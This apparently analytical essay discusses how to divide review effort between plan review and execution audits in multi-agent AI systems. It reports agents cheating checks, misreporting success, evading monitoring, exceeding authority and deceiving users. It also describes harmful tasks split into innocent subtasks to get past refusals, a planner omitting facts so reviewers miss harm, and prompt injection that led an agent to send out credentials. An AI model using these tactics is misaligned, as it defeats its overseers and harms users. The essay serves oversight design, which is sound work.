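Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, measured what happens when workers see less. They gave openly harmful requests to GPT-4o, first as a single agent and then as a planner with workers. The specialists each had only some of the tools, such as clicking or filling in forms:

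| Arrangement | Browser: refused in planning | Browser: harm completed | Code: refused in planning | Code: refused by workers | Code: harm completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 10% | 84% | 3% (after planning) | 9% |
| Planner and one worker, one action at a time | 82% | 3% | 38% | 17% | 25% |
| Planner and two specialists | 40% | 38% | 14% | 36% | 26% |
| Planner and three specialists | 43% | 27% | 14% | 39% | 24% |

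In the code tasks, workers refused many requests that the planner had accepted, perhaps because even part of a program often shows its purpose. In the browser tasks, the specialists refused at most 5%, since a single click reveals little. The planner with one browser worker completed less harm than the single agent, so delegation did not always increase harm. In a third set of tasks, on a desktop computer, the differences were small. The requests came from a malicious user, so the experiment shows how well honest workers recognise harm but not how a malicious planner would write its instructions.

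Ding and colleagues saw a similar effect with their innocent instructions. When GPT-5 wrote the subtasks and Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried them out, the share of tasks that ended in harm rose from 73.0% to 92.7%. Claude could not work out the user's original intention even when it read all the subtasks together. Narrow subtasks make it harder for workers to coordinate, but they also remove context that workers could use to recognise harm. A reviewer may not be able to reconstruct that context from the instructions.

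Auditing a plan works less well when the plan rests on a false premise. A planner that knows the staging server is in use can write "Wipe the staging server", which is what an honest planner would write if the server were spare. The instructions omit the fact that makes this harmful, so a reviewer could read every subtask and find nothing wrong, and an honest worker would then wipe the server.

The worker can, however, look at the server first. The copies of Mythos 5 that saw one tool result at a time recognised real systems far more often than the model that had spent hours on the exercise. A worker with a narrow subtask would also see the evidence without the planner's earlier reasoning. But those copies were asked directly whether each system was real. The migration worker would need a similar question, such as whether anything had written to the server in the past day, and permission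 to stop if the answer was yes.

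## How to divide review effort between plan and execution

A run can end in harm because its plan was bad, or because the agent did something harmful while carrying out a good plan. Oota and colleagues draw a similar distinction when they note that systems with a planner and an executor can fail at either stage. Reviewers have limited time, so a company has to decide how much of it to spend on each. A simple model with invented numbers can illustrate which facts about a job matter most. It has five quantities:

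- *b*: the chance that a plan is bad
- *p*: the share of bad plans that reviewers catch
- *q*: the chance of a harmful deviation under a good plan
- *e*: the share of harmful runs that an execution audit catches
- *r*: the share of the harm that is still reversible at that point

remaining harm = [*b*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *b*)*q*] × (1 − *e* × *r*)

The expression in square brackets is the chance that a run causes harm. It is the chance that the plan is bad and reviewers miss it, plus the chance that the plan is good but goes wrong in execution. The last part is the share of harm left after auditors catch some of the harmful runs and someone repairs what they can. For simplicity, we assume that every bad plan reviewers approve causes harm and that a plan they reject causes none.

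### Two jobs with opposite answers

In the first job, the migration agent follows a well-tested plan but has to deal with messy data, and the company keeps good backups. Suppose *b* is 2%, *q* is 5% and *r* is 0.8. Reviewers catch 60% of bad plans, and auditors catch half of the harmful runs:

remaining harm = [0.02 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.05] × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.057 × 0.6 ≈ 3.4%

In the second job, a very reliable agent sends customers' records to several outside firms, under a plan it wrote that morning. Now *b* is 10% and *q* only 0.2%. The company can rarely undo the damage if records go to the wrong firm, so *r* is 0.1. With the same reviewers and auditors, the remaining harm is about 4.0%. Better review has very different effects on the two jobs:

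| Change | First job | Second job |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 4.0% |
| Reviewers catch 80% of bad plans | 3.2% | 2.1% |
| Reviewers catch every bad plan | 2.9% | 0.2% |
| Auditors catch 75% of harmful runs | 2.3% | 3.9% |
| Auditors catch every harmful run | 1.1% | 3.8% |

In the first job, even perfect plan review reduces harm less than a moderate improvement in auditing does, because most of the harm starts in execution and most of it is reversible. In the second job, a moderate improvement in plan review halves the harm, while perfect auditing hardly reduces it.

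The formula also gives the effect of a small improvement in either kind of detection. Raising plan detection, *p*, by one percentage point lowers the remaining harm in proportion to *b*(1 − *e* × *r*), and raising audit detection, *e*, by one point lowers it in proportion to *r* times the expression in square brackets. In the first job, an extra point of audit detection lowers harm nearly four times as much as an extra point of plan detection, while in the second, the point of plan detection lowers it about 23 times as much.

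### The assumptions behind the answers

The model assumes that reviewers and auditors make independent errors, so an auditor is as likely to catch harm from a bad plan as from a deviation. That is doubtful if the same AI model both reviews and audits, or if the auditor only checks that the agent followed the plan. If the auditor never notices harm from a plan that the reviewer approved, the remaining harm in the first job rises from 3.4% to 3.7%. Raising audit detection to 75% then lowers it only to 2.8%, about the same as the 2.9% from perfect plan review. The advantage of auditing in the first job therefore depends on an auditor who checks the result for harm even when the agent followed an approved plan.

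Reversibility matters even more. If the company in the first job had no usable backups and *r* fell to 0.1, the remaining harm would rise to 5.4%, and better auditing would lower it only to 5.3%. The backups reduce harm by more than either perfect plan review or the improved audit would. Timing also affects *r*, since only a review before the call could have saved the PocketOS database. A single value of *r* can hide large differences between steps. If 399 of the migration's 400 calls are reversible and the other deletes the old database, early review should concentrate on the deletion.

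Other simplifications matter less here. Some bad plans turn out well, as the flawed credit card plan did in He's experiment, so the effective value of *b* is lower. Harm also varies in size, and a company should give more weight to losing every customer's records than to losing an afternoon's orders.

### Adding the reviewers' time

Raising plan detection by a point may reduce harm less than raising audit detection by a point, but it can still be the better use of review time if it takes much less of it. Suppose the company in the first job runs 50 migrations a week. Reviewing each plan for half a minute would take 25 minutes a week. If that catches 60% of the bad plans, it lowers the remaining harm from 4.1% to 3.4%.

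Now suppose the reviewers have another 500 minutes a week. They could read all of one 100,000-word trajectory. That would cover only one job in 50, so even if they caught everything in it, *e* would rise only from 0.50 to 0.51 and the harm would stay at about 3.4%. They could instead spend ten more minutes on every plan. If that raised *p* to 0.8, the harm would fall to 3.2%. Or they could spend ten minutes on each job checking the new database, the backups and the list of people with access. If that raised *e* to 0.75, the harm would fall to 2.3%.

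On these figures, the company should read every plan quickly and then spend the rest of its time checking results, even though the first job favours auditing. The 25 minutes spent reading plans reduce harm about 13 times as much per minute as checking results does. But this assumes that a half-minute reading catches 60% of bad plans, and the participants in He's experiment did far worse. The model also leaves out false alarms. If reviewers wrongly reject 10% of sound plans, they hold up about five good migrations a week, and someone has to spend time sorting those out.

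### The choice of executor can change the answer

The value of *q* depends heavily on which model carries out the plan. In December 2026 Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which includes a test of how often agents cheat by satisfying a check without doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* lists rates across 25 scenarios that range from 0.8% to 62.8%. The table below uses some of these rates as *q* and keeps everything else from the first job:

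| Executor | Cheating rate, used as *q* | Remaining harm | With perfect plan review | With 75% audit detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 2.9% | 2.4% | 1.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 30.4% | 29.9% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 37.4% | 36.9% | 24.9% |

The table shows that a company may gain more from changing the executor than from any kind of review. At the lowest rate, perfect plan review helps slightly more than the improved audit, but at the highest rates it makes almost no difference. These figures are not forecasts, because an ordinary migration may offer few chances to cheat and cheating does not always cause harm.

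A low cheating rate still matters when an agent has many chances to cheat. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that agents meet such chances many times a day. An agent that cheats 0.8% of the time has a 55% probability of cheating at least once in 100 independent chances.

Other tests give different rates and rankings. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* describes CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest rate on it, 11%, and Grok had 78%. On Gray Swan's test, Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% and ranked behind four OpenAI models. A company should therefore measure *q* on its own kind of work if it can. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions, which are closer to a company's own work than these tests are.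 About 2% of the sessions contained severe attempts to evade monitoring, and about 2% contained severe misreporting of success.

### A strong planner with weak workers

This arrangement can save a lot of money with little loss of performance. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*, Claude Fable 5 with Sonnet 5 workers reached 96% of Fable 5's own performance on BrowseComp, a test of web research, at 46% of the cost. *OptAgent* (2026) tried 25 pairings of planners and workers on building-management tasks and found that accuracy depended mainly on the planner.

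Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, found the same with much smaller models. They used GAIA, a test of questions that require tools. With its reasoning switched on, their planner scored 23.0%, 23.0% and 23.6% with workers of 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters (a rough measure of a model's size). With reasoning off, the scores were 7.9%, 12.7% and 13.3%. Switching on reasoning also helped more than replacing the 8-billion-parameter planner with one four times as large, so whether a planner is "strong" may depend as much on how it works as on its size.

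The workers in this arrangement can do harm by mistake. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* observes that less capable models are more likely to misread a situation and make obvious errors, which tests and checks on the results are well suited to catching. An outsider can also turn a worker against its user through prompt injection. In Gray Swan's tests, attackers compromised Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 94.3% of cases within 15 attacks, compared with 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so a cheap worker may be a poor choice for reading outside text.

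A planner with bad intent but no tools can act only through its instructions. These show what it requests but may omit important facts, as with the staging server. A trusted model should read all the subtasks together, including those the planner adds after seeing results. The workers cannot replace that reviewer. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a hacking group that got past safeguards by dividing a cyberattack among several agents.

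The strong model can also have a smaller role. In Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026), a cheaper model does all the work and asks a stronger one for advice when it gets stuck. Haiku, the cheapest of the three Claude models involved, scored 19.7% on BrowseComp alone and 41.2% with advice from Opus. Each piece of advice is typically 400 to 700 tokens long, so with a limit of three requests, a person could read all of it in about eight minutes. But the cheaper model decides when to ask, so it may never ask about a mistake it hasn't noticed.

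### A weaker, trusted planner with strong workers

When a trusted model plans the work, users have little reason to suspect the planner. The plan may still be bad, and *b* may rise, because a weaker model is more likely to overlook something. The workers are the more serious danger because they have the tools and are more capable. The plan specifies what should be done but reveals very little about how a strong worker will do it.

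In the extreme case, there is no plan to review. *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model that coordinates several leading models only by choosing which one should handle a request. An auditor would have to examine the chosen model's actions, or its product and the state it left behind.

A weaker planner can also reduce performance. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the same strong workers scored 80% under a stronger planner and 57% under a weaker one. Fine-tuning the weaker planner (training it further on relevant examples) raised the score to 68%. *SwarmBench* (2026) found that weak planners often need more interactions with their workers without getting better results, which gives an auditor more to read. Training can sometimes overcome the disadvantage. In *ToolOrchestra* (2025), a planner with only 8 billion parameters outperformed GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the same role,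 at equal cost, on a very difficult exam.

The planner could give strong workers smaller subtasks to limit what each can do unnoticed. But it would then have to make more technical decisions itself, and a weak planner is most likely to fail at those. A company that chooses this arrangement should put most of its review effort into execution and give each worker only the permissions its subtask needs.

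### One strong model in both roles

A model that both plans and acts can cause harm in either role. Its plan gives the weakest evidence of what it will do, because a model that doesn't have to write instructions for workers can keep an aim in its private reasoning. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its authority and used some form of deception. An auditor should therefore check the systems the agent accessed and test the claims in its closing report.

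Using different models for planning and execution does not necessarily make an agent less capable. In experiments where older models used websites, *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) found that pairs of different models generally did better than one model doing both.

A company that wants to keep a single strong model can use a program to hold it to its approved plan. How much this reduces accuracy depends on how much the agent needs to learn during the work. *AgentOrch* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared complete workflows written in advance with step-by-step work on 650 office procedures. Working step by step was more accurate by 8.5 percentage points for Claude Opus 5 and 15.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it required about 23 times as many model calls on average. Part of the gap arose because only the step-by-step agents saw the actual inputs. Letting the models revise their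 workflows after trial runs raised accuracy by an average of 6.2 points. A company could also let the model revise its plan after a trial run and have a reviewer approve it then, when the plan is better and there are some results to look at.

### Where to spend the effort

Approval before execution is most useful for irreversible steps, provided that requests are rare and each names the exact action. Users of Anthropic's Claude Code approved about 93% of the permission prompts they saw, and paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. The migration agent could ask for approval just before it deletes the old database and include the comparison results in the request. The manager would then judge one action with nearly all the evidence available.

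Enforcing the plan reduces *q*. If a program blocked 80% of the harmful deviations in the first job, the remaining harm would fall from 3.4% to 1.1%, a larger improvement than perfect plan review or the better audit. In the second job it would fall only from 4.0% to 3.8%, because enforcing a bad plan does not improve it. Enforcement suits predictable work and deviations that a program can detect, such as a call to a forbidden server, but is less useful against a bad phone number format.

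Limits on what an agent can reach are simpler to enforce than a full plan. When Anthropic confined Claude Code's commands to a restricted area of the user's computer, permission prompts fell by 84%. Such limits can also work when the request itself is harmful. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending login credentials to an outside address, and Claude obeyed in 24 of 25 attempts. A reviewer might have approved the instructions too, since they looked like ordinary work, but a block on outside connections would have stopped the transfer.

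Sampling trajectories at random can reveal common problems but will usually miss rare ones. Suppose models audit 40 trajectories a month and recognise half of the harmful deviations in them. If 5% of all trajectories contain one, the chance of finding at least one that month is 64%. If only 0.2% do, the chance is 4%. Having people check the trajectories that the models flag won't catch deviations the models miss. NIST, the US standards agency, used a similar method to look for cheating in AI evaluations. People validated each case the search tool found, but the agency warned that the tool could have missed others.

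When the company can specify what it wants, the product is worth testing on every run, because repeating a test takes almost no effort. The tests have to cover the right behaviour, and someone other than the agent should write or check them. Some developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct, but the hidden changes that Sun and colleagues planted show that this is unsafe. Separate checks on backups, permissions and other systems can catch some damage that product tests miss.

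### Concentrating on one or the other

Reviewing plans can stop one mistake from spoiling many runs. Each workflow in *AgentOrch* served about five versions of the same procedure, and reviewing a plan once before the first run takes far less work than auditing every run. When the harm is irreversible, only a review before the action helps. But reviewers can stop a bad plan only if they recognise it, and spending longer on a six-line plan may not reveal a fault that lies in the data. An audit of the first run could find that fault in time to protect later runs, as long as the company can repair any harm from the first.

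The argument for concentrating on execution is that an audit can catch harm from both bad plans and deviations, while even perfect plan review catches only harm from bad plans. But auditing cannot undo irreversible harm, which is why perfect auditing left 3.8% in the second job. An audit may also miss the cause of harm. Anthropic warns that after a malicious tool result has steered an agent into leaking data, the log may show only a successful, authorised call.

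Sometimes the company can change the job so that it depends less on catching every mistake in advance. If the migration agent disconnects the old database and keeps it for a month instead of deleting it, an auditor has a month to find missing records and restore them. Keeping the old database doesn't help if the agent sends the records to a stranger, so the company has to review or block that step before it runs.
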